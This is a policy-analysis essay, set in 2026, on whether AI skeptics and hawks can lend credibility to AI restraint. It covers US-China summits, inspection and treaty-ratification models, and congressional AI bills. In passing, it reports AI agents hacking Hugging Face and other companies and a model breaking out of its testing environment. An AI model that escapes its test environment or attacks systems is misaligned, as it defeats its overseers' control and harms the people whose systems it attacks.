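But the president's party usually loses seats in midterm elections, and voters had many other things to be angry about. Candidates from both parties also campaigned on AI, often citing job losses and electricity bills, so a vote for a Democrat wasn't clearly a vote for limits on AI. AI did not seem to have decided votes outside some local races and ballot measures, according to Transformer's post-election analysis, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*.

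The same analysis found that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and that groups favoring safety did well. This is mild evidence that supporting AI rules didn't seriously hurt candidates. It doesn't show that supporting the rules won votes, because campaign groups choose whom to support and may pick candidates who were likely to win anyway. We also can't tell from the elections whether the June controls changed anyone's mind, because all voters had experienced them and there is no comparison group.

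### Nobody seems to have tested the messenger

No published experiment appears to give people the same argument for regulating AI and vary only whether a skeptic, an accelerationist or a longtime safety advocate makes it. Researchers have varied the source of messages about AI's effect on the environment, which is a different question.

*Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism*, from the Institute for Family Studies, came fairly close to testing this. It reports that voters agreed more strongly with statements about AI from Pope Leo XIV and Hawley than with one from Marc Andreessen. But the three statements differed, so voters may have preferred the arguments rather than the speakers, and none of the three men was acting against type. A better test would have attributed Hawley's statement to Andreessen.

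Most other studies vary the message. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argue that concrete harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, raise concern more effectively than talk of extinction. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports on focus groups whose members used dials to record their reactions as they listened. Conservatives and liberals of both sexes responded well to a story that began with jobs and children, moved on to the OpenAI agents that hacked Hugging Face, and ended with future catastrophes. If one story works on both sides, advocates may gain more by improving it than by searching for a convert to tell it. But people who react well in a focus group may not support a law, especially after hearing its opponents' arguments.

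*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) varies the rule itself, for example by asking whether people prefer national or international regulation. In *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), reading about parties' deceptive use of AI made people more likely to support a complete stop to AI development. Among people who had not read about it, 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats supported a stop. Soon afterward, the parties' views of AI companies moved the other way, which suggests that partisan positions on AI are still unsettled.

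A proper experiment could copy the Arctic one. Respondents would read about a fictional president, either an accelerationist or a longtime advocate of AI safety, who either halts the training of more capable models or leaves the rules alone. They would then say whether they approved and how likely they thought a catastrophe was. The second question matters because a president could win support for a halt without convincing anyone that AI was dangerous. Some respondents might also read that the government refused to publish its reasons, to measure the damage done by secrecy.

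Assuming four equal groups and approval near 50 percent, such a study would need about 1,900 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 13-point advantage, the size of the hawk's advantage in the second Arctic experiment. It would need about 12,500 to have the same chance of detecting a 5-point advantage.

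## Did a hawkish president make US-Chinese AI restraint more credible?

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, when Joe Biden was president. The Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI, the Chinese objected to American limits on technology exports, and the talks ended without a joint statement. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this commitment in their published accounts of the meeting, though neither could check whether the other was complying.

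Biden had been tough on China, barring Chinese companies in 2022 from buying the most advanced American AI chips. But Trump looked more like the hawk the theory describes, because he had started a trade war with China in his first term. Trump met Xi three times between May and November 2026.

### Beijing and Washington

At the first meeting, in Beijing in May, the Americans offered talks on AI safety. Arms Control Today's *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (2026) compares the two governments' accounts of the summit. The White House claimed Xi had agreed that Iran can't have a nuclear weapon and that North Korea should give up its own, but Chinese statements affirmed neither claim. Their accounts differed in a similar way over AI later in the year.

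On September 22, two days before Xi's visit to the White House, Trump told the United Nations that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. *Trump Had the Chance to Address U.S.-China AI Safety* (Prescott 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, adds that Trump compared worries about AI safety to climate change and other supposed hoaxes, and promised to "encourage" AI, "not rein it in". On the morning of the summit, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Hours later, Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control".

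But Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump's Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, had met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York that week and proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the summit, both governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements, which match almost word for word, except that the American one says "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one says "AI". Trump prefers "Super Intelligence". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the White House said Xi had agreed to use the term, but the Chinese announcement doesn't support that claim.

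### What each side said about Shenzhen

The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails". BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives the phrase as "minimum guardrails", and adds that the two men discussed superintelligence without discussing what it meant.

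The official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), mentions no guardrails. It reports that Xi said the two countries "should" coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. It says elsewhere that the two sides "agreed" to draw up a plan for relations in general, so the different wording on AI was probably deliberate.

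The next day Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had also agreed on military AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, while the second would let drones choose all their own targets once a general had ordered the attack. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the summit, neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

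| Meeting | What the leaders reportedly agreed | American source | Chinese source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lima, November 2024 | Human control over the use of nuclear weapons | Published statement | Published statement |
| Washington, September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Published statement | Published statement |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Some common guardrails | Trump's remarks | Absent from Xinhua's account |
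| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Human involvement in military decisions | Bessent's interview | Absent from Xinhua's account |

None of this is a signed agreement. The only limit on AI use that both governments put in writing is the one Biden obtained. The dialogue and the channel are useful, but they don't restrain anything, because a government can report every incident and still build whatever it likes.

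The comparison with Biden is too rough to show that a hawk did worse. Trump was asking for more, since the Shenzhen promise goes far beyond nuclear weapons. Bessent may have overstated what Xi said, or Xi may have been saving a written promise for the presidents' next meeting, planned for December in Miami.

### Is Trump a hawk?

Trump is easier to classify on AI than on China. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) describes him as arguing for unrestricted development to preserve America's lead. That makes him an accelerationist, so he would be acting against type if he accepted a real limit.

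Trump and his government seem to lean in different directions on China. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists hostile American acts from around the time of the May summit. The State Department had sanctioned three Chinese firms for satellite images that helped Iran strike American forces, and the White House had accused Chinese entities in a memo of stealing AI on an "industrial" scale. But Trump called arms sales to Taiwan "a very good negotiating chip". The Heritage Foundation (2026), a conservative think tank, noted in September that a White House review was still holding up a package of weapons for Taiwan worth more than $14 billion.

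The president may have the disadvantages of being known as both a hawk and a dealmaker. Voters have little reason to think he supports a deal reluctantly, because he has plainly wanted deals with Xi. Beijing has little reason to think he is sincere, because his Commerce Department tightened the controls on AI chips three days before he met Xi in Shenzhen. A more generous reading is that the chip controls give him room to negotiate by protecting him from the charge of going soft on China. Even then, that room would depend on the policies Beijing resents most.

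Trump also distanced himself from the diplomacy. In September he rejected guardrails in public and left the talks to Bessent, so hardly anyone could accuse him of breaking his word if he let the incident channel lapse.

Trump came closest to acting against type in November, when he talked of guardrails eight weeks after ridiculing the idea. He might have learned something in between. Prescott reports that in late September OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after one of them broke out of its testing environment. But Trump's party had also just lost both houses of Congress, and he didn't say what had changed his mind.

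The guardrails also required the president to give up very little. Bessent said, as reassurance, that competition over AI would not affect the military agreement, but this also suggests that the United States had given up nothing that mattered to the competition. A president could have made the same remarks whether he had become frightened of AI or wanted a good headline.

### Is Xi the dove?

For Goldfien, the most promising pair of leaders is an elected hawk and an unelected dove. Xi at least sounds like a dove on AI, because he called for human control in both Washington and Shenzhen. Roytburg points out that Xi's words closely echoed speeches at the UN Security Council the day before, and that they let Beijing present itself as the responsible power while Trump claimed China shared his hands-off approach.

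A country that is behind in AI has a reason to want the leader to slow down whether or not it fears AI, so Xi's words are weak evidence of what he believes. His other requests are a little more informative. According to Roytburg, one of Xi's main aims in Washington was to get looser controls on chips, which would let China build AI faster. That aim fits a wish to catch up better than a wish to slow everyone down, although he could sincerely want both.

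Support for a limit that hurt China would be better evidence. In July China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with 29 member countries, to share AI with the developing world. Open models that anyone can download are central to the organization's appeal, so Xi would undermine his own strategy if he proposed keeping the most dangerous models closed. There is little sign so far of such a proposal. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology".

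Chinese commentators are just as suspicious of Trump. Before the September summit, state media and commentators said his administration wanted to talk because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and they expected it to tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway (Asia Times, 2026). So people on each side can explain the other's interest in safety as an attempt to slow down a rival that is winning. Someone who believes this about Trump won't conclude from his offer to talk that AI is dangerous or that he would keep a bargain.

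State media write partly to encourage their readers, and Chinese officials may privately think otherwise. A center at Shanghai's Fudan University (2026) was more hopeful after the Beijing summit. It called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and said the meeting had helped put the subject on a more pragmatic footing. Neither argument depends on Trump being a hawk.

### An opening or a missed chance?

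Brundage and Werner argued in 2025 that Trump's taste for deals based on shared interests gave him an opening with China. The events of 2026 partly support them, since Trump obtained a standing dialogue and an incident channel, which Biden's officials had not obtained in Geneva. In *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal*, published just before the Washington summit, Campbell (2026) thought a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but saw a chance of narrower cooperation on the worst risks, and that assessment is still fair.

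Other writers want the talks without any concessions. The Council on Foreign Relations article discussed earlier recommends a dialogue on safety alongside tighter export controls, and in November the administration did roughly that. This approach is attractive because the United States loses almost nothing if China is insincere, but for the same reason, China learns almost nothing about whether the Americans are sincere. The approach could also endanger the talks. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) predicts that the new chip controls will test the détente.

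Prescott is much harsher, and thinks people may remember the September summit as a "fatal blunder" if a serious AI accident happens before governments act. Trump brought the heads of AI companies together with Xi for a state dinner, not a negotiation. Prescott also doubts that the hotline is significant, and suggests it may just mean that Bessent and He will pick up their phones in a crisis.

His complaint is strongest on timing. OpenAI had already stopped training its best models, so the United States would have given up less than usual by agreeing to a temporary halt. Trump could have offered to extend the pause to other American companies if China did the same. Xi might well have refused, but each government would have learned more about the other from the offer than it did from the dinner.

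Prescott may undervalue the hotline, though. If an American AI agent escaped and attacked Chinese computers, both governments would want Beijing to know that it was an accident. A call would be worth making even if they trusted each other little, because neither would gain by misleading the other.

### Promises that don't rely on the president

If Chinese officials can't rely on Trump's reputation or guess at his successor's, something else has to make American promises credible. Patell and Guest consider what could support one such promise, that the United States would never use powerful AI to threaten another country's survival. They cite research finding that a reputation for restraint makes such reassurances more credible, which puts a hawk at a disadvantage.

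They also argue that a rival may not need complete reassurance. Suppose China would lose 10 by attacking the United States to stop it from gaining a decisive lead, and 100 if it waited and the Americans used such a lead to dominate it. China would attack if it put the chance of being dominated above 10 percent. Suppose it sees a 50 percent chance that a decisive lead is possible, a 60 percent chance that the Americans would get it, and a 50 percent chance that they would abuse it. Multiplying these gives a 15 percent chance of being dominated, so China would attack. If American promises reduced only the last figure, from 50 percent to 30, the chance of being dominated would fall to 9 percent, and China would hold back.

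Some of the measures Patell and Guest suggest are available now. A president could put officials with a record of restraint in charge of secret weapons programs. Congress could insist on being consulted before any first strike, including a covert one. Companies could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave. Each measure is weak by itself, since officials leave and users often find ways to make models break their rules, but Patell and Guest hope several together might be enough.

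They also suggest that the Pentagon could revise its directive on autonomous weapons. A published rule would make the Shenzhen promise more concrete, at least by settling whether the promise covers every decision or only major operations. But Patell and Guest warn that a sudden change to the directive might make rivals think the United States had invented something alarming.

More ambitious measures would take the choice away from the president. An "active shield" is a weapon built so that it can fire only after an enemy attacks. But the weapon has to detect whether an attack has happened, and both sides would have reasons to fool it. A missile that disables itself on entering Chinese airspace would be simpler, because it only has to track its own location. China would still need to be sure that the Americans had no other missiles.

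Automatic degradation would punish a broken promise instead of preventing it. For example, a switch might cut the power to American military data centers if sensors detected an American first strike. An enemy might try to trigger the switch with faked evidence.

Patell and Guest's idea of placing assets in escrow could work with AI chips. The United States would keep many of its chips in a country it had little control over, and use them remotely. If it broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. This avoids the problem of when to return the deposit, because the United States could use the chips all along. But an America strong enough to dominate China might also be strong enough to take its chips back, and chips that are valuable today might be worth little to a country that AI had made enormously rich. The arrangement could also help enforce a halt in AI development, since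 the host could cut off the chips if the United States resumed training.

Patell and Guest admit that the United States is very unlikely to accept the most ambitious of these ideas today. In a RAND essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr proposes combining mutual restraint with resilience. That may win domestic support more easily, because a country that could withstand a rival's cheating doesn't need to trust the rival as much.

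### Inspections that reveal too much

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) ask why rivals pay for arms races when they could agree to stop and both be richer. They argue that fear of cheating can't fully explain this, because a government can prove it is complying by letting inspectors in. With enough monitoring there is "no need for trust", and it doesn't matter whether either side is aggressive. The obstacle is that inspectors who see enough to catch cheating may also see things that would help their own side win a war.

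An agreement therefore has to meet two requirements. Inspections must be revealing enough to deter cheating, and they mustn't be so revealing that the inspecting side would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. In a simplified version of their model, which ignores the passage of time, a government has no reason to cheat secretly if

(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that a secret program succeeds before anyone can react, and τ is the chance that inspectors catch it if it doesn't. S is what the cheater loses when the agreement collapses, G is the gain from success, and k is the cost of the program. The left side is the expected punishment. The cheater is punished after success as well as after detection, because a successful program soon becomes obvious.

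The more a government could gain by secretly building powerful AI, the closer the inspections have to be. With λ = 0.2, S = 10 and k = 2, inspectors need to catch at least 25 percent of unfinished programs if G is 30, and at least 75 percent if G is 50. Suppose inspections good enough to catch more than 60 percent would expose too many military secrets. The two governments can then reach an agreement when G is 30, but not when it is 50.

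If China refused to let foreigners into its data centers, it might be protecting something other than a forbidden model. Saddam Hussein obstructed weapons inspectors in Iraq although he no longer had the banned weapons they were looking for. The inspectors needed to visit his palaces and question the office that ran his personal security, and what they learned could have helped the United States, which was trying to overthrow him. American officials took his obstruction as proof that he still had the weapons.

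Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not aircraft, whose limits would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would show how few weapons it had. A country that is further behind in AI than it admits might have the same worry.

Reagan's reputation as a hawk can't explain why the INF Treaty talks failed in 1981 to 1983 and later succeeded, because he was just as much a hawk both times. Better inspections might explain it, although the Soviet Union had also changed leaders. According to Coe and Vaynman, the Americans proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the first round, and later realized that they couldn't accept these themselves because Soviet inspectors would see too much. In the second round, they proposed access to a single factory, with a sensor that could tell whether a missile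 leaving the gate was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

The largest data centers are like battleships in that they are big, take a long time to build and use a great deal of power, so satellites can probably find most of them. AI models are more like cyber weapons, which Coe and Vaynman expect to be harder to limit than warships because they are small and look much like civilian products. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) point out in *Dual Use Deception* that governments also don't want to lose the civilian uses of a technology when they limit the military ones. The same chips that serve hospitals could also train a forbidden model. To check whether they do, inspectors would have to look inside the data center, where a company keeps its trade secrets and perhaps does work for the army.

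A limit on the number and size of data centers might therefore need fairly few inspections, and a halt in training would need many more. A ban on research would be even harder to verify, because researchers can work almost anywhere. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a paper in June 2026 on how governments might verify such a ban.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral inspector could help by reporting only whether a country was complying, if both sides trusted the inspector. Better sensors could also help. The AI equivalent of the sensor at the factory gate would be a device on each chip that showed how the chip was being used without revealing the model. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that such hardware could take several years to develop.

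### How much trust would still be necessary?

Suppose China would gain 8 from a halt that both countries kept, and lose 12 if it stopped while the Americans secretly went on. Without inspections, it should accept an American offer only if it thinks the offer is at least 60 percent likely to be sincere. If inspections caught 75 percent of cheating early enough to prevent any harm, China's expected loss from an insincere offer would fall to 3, and the required likelihood would fall to 27 percent. If inspections caught 95 percent, it would fall to 7 percent.

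If Chinese officials thought a hawk's offer was 50 percent likely to be sincere and a dove's 70 percent, they would accept only the dove's offer without inspections. They would accept either offer if inspections caught three quarters of cheating. Who makes the offer stops mattering to a rival once inspectors can catch cheating quickly enough for the rival to respond, without learning too much else.

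The promise that Bessent described falls far short of this condition. Nobody can tell from outside whether a human approved a strike, and an inspector inside a command center would learn far more than either government could tolerate. So the one limit on the use of AI that the Americans say they obtained in Shenzhen depends heavily on trust in the leaders who made it.

A president's reputation could still affect whether inspections are acceptable at all. Saddam feared inspectors because he knew what the American government wanted to do with the information. If a president's officials talked openly of sabotaging Chinese AI, Beijing would have good reason to refuse inspections that it might accept from a less hostile government. The same president might have an advantage at home, because an AI treaty would probably put Chinese inspectors in American data centers, and a dove would struggle to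 persuade the Senate to approve that.

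## Can safety advocates borrow a skeptic's credibility?

A dove who wanted the Senate to approve an AI treaty could ask a respected hawk to vouch for it, but the hawk would probably want something in return. Kreps, Saunders and Schultz, in *The Ratification Premium* (2018), argue that doves can get arms treaties approved if they make such concessions. They suggest that Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat who lost to Nixon in 1968, could also have opened relations with China, but would have had to give up more at home than Nixon did.

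### How a paid endorsement can still be believable

Their model has a president, a pivotal senator whose vote decides whether a treaty passes, and an endorser, a senator who specializes in defense. The president and the endorser know whether the rival will keep the treaty, but the pivotal senator does not. All three want to save money on arms, and they want their country to stay strong relative to the rival. Each one's payoff is

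(1 − m) + g × m / (m + f)

Here m is the share of national resources the United States spends on arms, f is the rival's share, and g measures how hawkish the person is.

Suppose both countries spend 20 percent and the treaty would halve that. If the rival complies, the balance of power stays the same and everyone gains 0.10 from the lower spending. If the rival cheats, the American share of combined spending falls from a half to a third, and each person loses g/6. A dovish president with a g of 0.5 would lose only about 0.08, less than the saving, and so would sign even knowing that the rival will cheat. A pivotal senator with a g of 1.2 would lose 0.20, or 0.10 after the saving. This senator learns nothing from the dove's signature and votes for the treaty only if the rival seems more likely than not to comply.

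The endorser also has a g of 1.2, but belongs to the other party and would enjoy denying the president a victory. If that pleasure is worth 0.14, the endorser needs a side payment of at least 0.04 to support a safe treaty and at least 0.24 to support an unsafe one. The president gains 0.10 from a safe treaty and will pay 0.04 for it, but gains less than 0.02 from an unsafe one and won't pay 0.24. The endorsement is therefore informative even though everyone knows about the payment, because the pivotal senator can conclude that the treaty is safe when the endorser accepts a small payment.

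This works only if the pivotal senator can see the president's concession and doesn't benefit much from it. A president could win votes for an unsafe treaty by offering something that most senators wanted anyway. Party hostility can also prevent a deal. If the endorser valued defeating the president at 0.25, a safe treaty would require a concession of 0.15, more than the treaty is worth to the president.

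### What four treaties cost

Kreps and her co-authors compare two pairs of nuclear agreements. In each pair, a Republican president signed the first agreement and a Democrat signed the second.

| Agreement | President | What the president offered | Result in the Senate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I, 1972 | Nixon | New submarines and bombers, which he already wanted | 88 to 2 |
| SALT II, 1979 | Carter | Growth of about 4 percent in the defense budget | Carter withdrew it |
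| SORT, 2002 | George W. Bush | Almost nothing | Unanimous |
| New START, 2010 | Obama | $85 billion for the nuclear arsenal over ten years | 71 to 26 |

Nixon's concessions to win support for SALT I did him little harm. The military chiefs demanded new weapons in return for their support, but Kissinger later said the administration was "determined to do" these things anyway. Senator Henry Jackson, the leading Democratic hawk, settled for a promise that the next agreement would set equal limits.

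Carter had talked of eliminating nuclear weapons in his inaugural address and had canceled a new bomber. Jackson compared SALT II to appeasing Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader in the Senate, wanted to be president and also opposed the treaty. That left Sam Nunn, a Georgia Democrat whom other senators trusted on defense. Lawton Chiles of Florida explained that SALT was so complicated that "it hurts your head", so senators looked for a colleague they could trust. In return for his support, Nunn asked for the defense budget to grow by 4 to 5 percent after inflation, when Carter had requested 3 percent. Carter resisted for months and announced about 4 percent on December 12, 1979. Later that month the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and he gave up on the treaty. The political scientist Dan Caldwell thinks the Senate would have approved it in the second half of August, so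 bargaining for months may have hurt Carter more than agreeing to Nunn's request would have.

Obama promised $80 billion for modernizing nuclear weapons when he submitted New START, hoping to win over Jon Kyl, the Republican whom the party had more or less deputized to negotiate. After Republicans gained seats in the 2010 midterms, he added about $4 billion, but Kyl came out against the treaty anyway. Obama kept the offer open and won endorsements from Bob Corker of Tennessee and several Republican former secretaries of state.

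The comparison between Bush and Obama is the better of the two because their treaties had similar terms. But Russia invaded Georgia between the two treaties, which gave senators a new reason for doubt whoever was president. The case is also stronger evidence that Obama's money won votes than that Corker's endorsement informed anyone. Many Republicans wanted the new weapons, so some may have voted for the package without becoming any surer that the treaty was safe.

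The new arms that a dove accepts in exchange for a treaty reduce the restraint it achieves. Obama lowered the limit on deployed warheads but also funded a new generation of weapons. Kreps and colleagues point out that a committed dove may end up with more total military effort than a moderate one. For example, a dove who cuts 10 units of arms but adds 6 to get the deal has made a net cut of 4, while a moderate who cuts 5 and adds none has made a net cut of 5. Voters tend to notice only the treaty, if they notice it at all. In a poll taken just before the vote on New START, 83 percent of Americans had heard little or nothing about it.

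Winning support for restraint on AI would probably take more concessions than winning support for arms control. Few interest groups lobby about arms control, but many lobby about trade. Kreps and her co-authors expect this lobbying to increase the number of people who want something in return for their support and to reduce the president's advantage in information. AI resembles trade in both respects.

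### Who can tell the industry to give way?

Safety advocates might also ask a skeptic to carry warnings to AI companies. Two wars suggest that the choice of go-between affects whether a warning is believed. After Argentina seized the Falkland Islands in 1982, Alexander Haig, the American secretary of state, sent an envoy to warn the Argentine leader, General Galtieri, that Britain would fight. Galtieri replied that it wouldn't, and he was wrong. In June 1999, during NATO's bombing of Serbia, the Russian envoy Viktor Chernomyrdin went to Belgrade. According to a Russian source, the Russians told Slobodan Milošević to take the threat of a ground attack seriously, and he accepted NATO's terms.

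Kydd (2003), in *Which Side Are You On?*, attributes the difference to the mediators' sympathies. Haig favored Britain, so he would have given the same warning if the British had been bluffing. Russia favored Serbia and would have told Milošević to hold out if it had thought he could. Kydd also concludes, more surprisingly, that a neutral mediator who only wants peace is no more believable than Haig.

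Suppose AI companies have to decide whether to accept safety audits that would cost them 3. If they refuse, safety advocates may fight back and win a harsher law that would cost them 10. The companies should accept the audits if the chance of that law is 80 percent and refuse if it is 20 percent. They ask a go-between who has counted the votes in Congress. A go-between who only wants to avoid a fight will say 80 percent whatever the truth, to get the companies to accept the audits, so the companies have no reason to listen. A go-between who shares the industry's costs, and would lose another 2 if the advocates fought back and won, has a reason to be honest. When the real chance is 20 percent, this person loses 2.4 on average by telling the truth (20 percent of 12) and 3 by raising a false alarm.

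Too much sympathy also makes the advice unreliable. A go-between who hated audits even more than the companies did might say 20 percent every time, hoping the companies would hold out. Kydd therefore finds that a useful mediator must favor the listener, but not too strongly.

Kydd notes that this differs from Calvert's argument for the biased adviser. In Calvert's argument, advice is valuable when it is surprising, and the adviser doesn't choose strategically what to say. Kydd's mediator does choose strategically, and has a reason to be honest because he leans towards the listener.

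A skeptic could therefore be believable when warning companies that a harsher law is coming, but this warning is a claim about votes and would give the companies no reason to think AI is dangerous. The same skeptic could not easily persuade safety advocates to settle for less, because advocates will more readily believe that a stronger bill would fail if they hear it from someone who wanted that bill. A deal may need two brokers, each talking mostly to their own side.

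Few people can act as this kind of go-between, because they have to sympathize with one side and know the other well, and knowing people well often leads to sympathizing with them. Haig's long association with British officials helped him see that they would fight, but it also gave the Argentines reason to distrust him. A skeptic who spent years with safety advocates could lose the industry's trust in the same way.

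Kydd cites a scholar with a different account, who thinks that Russia no longer shared Milošević's aims by 1999 and that the threat of invasion mattered little. *Biased Mediation* uses a different model from Kydd's and finds that once both sides have accepted a mediator, biased and unbiased mediators are equally effective at promoting peace.

### Obernolte looks for a Democrat

Two such brokers bargained over AI in Congress in 2026. Jay Obernolte, the Republican with close ties to the industry, wanted a federal law to override state AI laws. He tried for months to find a Democrat to join him, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts agreed, and wrote that the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her. IAPP's *A view from DC* describes her part in the negotiations as bringing "bipartisan legitimacy" to his framework.

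So the borrowing went in the opposite direction from the one Kreps and her co-authors describe. A politician close to the industry borrowed credibility from the side that wanted more regulation, and conceded federal safety rules in return.

On June 4, the two released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, as Roll Call reported in *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). The White House had asked for something similar in March. It argued that AI development is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" that states shouldn't regulate, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*.

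Trahan's support did not win over her party. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) notes that the House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. Safety groups also rejected the override, although one of them praised the bipartisanship. The commentary from the Institute for Law & AI concluded that the override made the whole draft worse than no bill. An endorser is most persuasive to colleagues who think she is at least as hard to please as they are, but Trahan was willing to give up more state authority than most of those who shared her concerns.

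The override would have reduced restraint more directly than Obama's new weapons did. Suppose state laws provide 3 units of restraint, and a federal law that replaces them provides 4. The gain is only 1 unit. If the states would have added another 2 units during the three years, the country ends up with 4 units instead of 5, and safety advocates have given something up in exchange for less restraint.

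Safety advocates soon had to concede less. On July 23, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with three sponsors from each party, according to Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI, had worried about the June draft. In a statement published by Capitol Releases, Purser welcomed the new bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" and called it the strongest AI safety proposal so far. Obernolte still got uniform national standards, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) presents as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules.

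In September a coalition that included the Center for AI Safety's political arm, Consumer Reports and the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Senate leaders that it opposed this kind of trade altogether. In a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), the coalition wrote that Congress should not "eliminate strong state laws in exchange for weaker federal standards". The next day Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. By December, according to Transformer, Trahan had a revised bill that would leave stronger state laws alone but set no binding federal safety standards.

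Refusing to make concessions is a reasonable strategy if the coalition's bargaining position will improve with time. Obama had to concede more after his party lost the midterms, and safety advocates could expect to concede less after Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. But Carter also had reason to think he could wait.

### One Republican from Utah

House Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 with Celeste Maloy of Utah, its only Republican backer. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) lists mandatory safety frameworks and incident reports for developers, civil penalties, and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Transformer adds that the draft would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast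 AI's abilities grow, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

Nothing in the announcement suggests that Maloy used to dismiss the danger, or that she now thinks it is severe. Her support for a bill this strong would be striking if she were a known skeptic. Jacobs talked about models that break out of test environments and hack other companies, and Beyer about recent incidents and warnings from experts. Maloy said that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework", and that the bill would leave Utah and other states room to set their own safeguards. A conservative who believes in states' rights and outside inspection could say that about almost any industry.

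Her remark about Utah may also show what she wanted in return. If so, it was a very small concession, because the Democrats wanted to protect state laws too. A small concession can mean that a tough endorser has found the bill sound, as in the ratification model, or that the endorser already agreed with the sponsors, in which case her name adds little to theirs.

The larger problem is that even with a Democratic Congress, the sponsors would have to persuade Trump to sign the bill or win two-thirds of each house. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) noted in June that the White House had been skeptical of any approach that imposes strict requirements on companies. To override a veto, the sponsors would need dozens of Republicans who have shown no interest so far, and those Republicans would have to trust Maloy on AI as senators trusted Nunn on missiles.

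Obernolte would be a more useful endorser. He has a master's degree in artificial intelligence, and Republicans who worry about burdening the industry know he shares that concern. But he would presumably ask for some of his override back. The sponsors could offer him something that weakens restraint less, such as exemptions for small developers, faster reviews or a single federal form that satisfies every state's reporting rules. Kreps and her co-authors expect favors related to the subject of the treaty to work best, because an endorser who took an unrelated favor would find it hard to argue that the deal was safe.

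### A thousand signatures against Anthropic

In November, safety advocates got well-known skeptics and accelerationists to sign a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic AI risk, organized the statement and counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The signers included the skeptic Steven Pinker and the accelerationist Guillaume Verdon, along with researchers who fear AI could kill everyone.

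Agreement between people with different biases can be very good evidence. If a prosecutor and a defense lawyer both say that a witness is lying, the witness probably is. But they have to agree about the same thing. Two people could sign the statement and still give Anthropic opposite advice, if one believes the company is building dangerous machines too fast and the other believes it exaggerates the danger to get rules that suit it.

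Suppose 60 of every 100 signers think Anthropic should slow down and the other 40 think it should stop lobbying for regulation. All 100 agree that it isn't a safe company, but no more than 60 support any one proposal for what to do next. A senator who took the statement to mean that all 100 want to slow AI down would be badly misled.

The main charge, that Anthropic races to build what it warns against, is also one of hypocrisy. A person can accuse someone of hypocrisy without sharing their beliefs, as when an atheist complains that a bishop doesn't pray. Pinker's signature is therefore no new evidence of whether he thinks self-improving AI could escape human control.

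The skeptics and accelerationists were acting in character when they signed the statement. Accelerationists had been attacking Anthropic for years, and a skeptic has an obvious reason to dislike a company that predicts disaster. The safety researchers were the surprising signers, because Anthropic presents itself as the company that takes their concerns most seriously, and signing could offend their friends and possible employers. The statement is therefore better evidence that Anthropic had disappointed people who worry about AI than that skeptics and accelerationists had started to worry.

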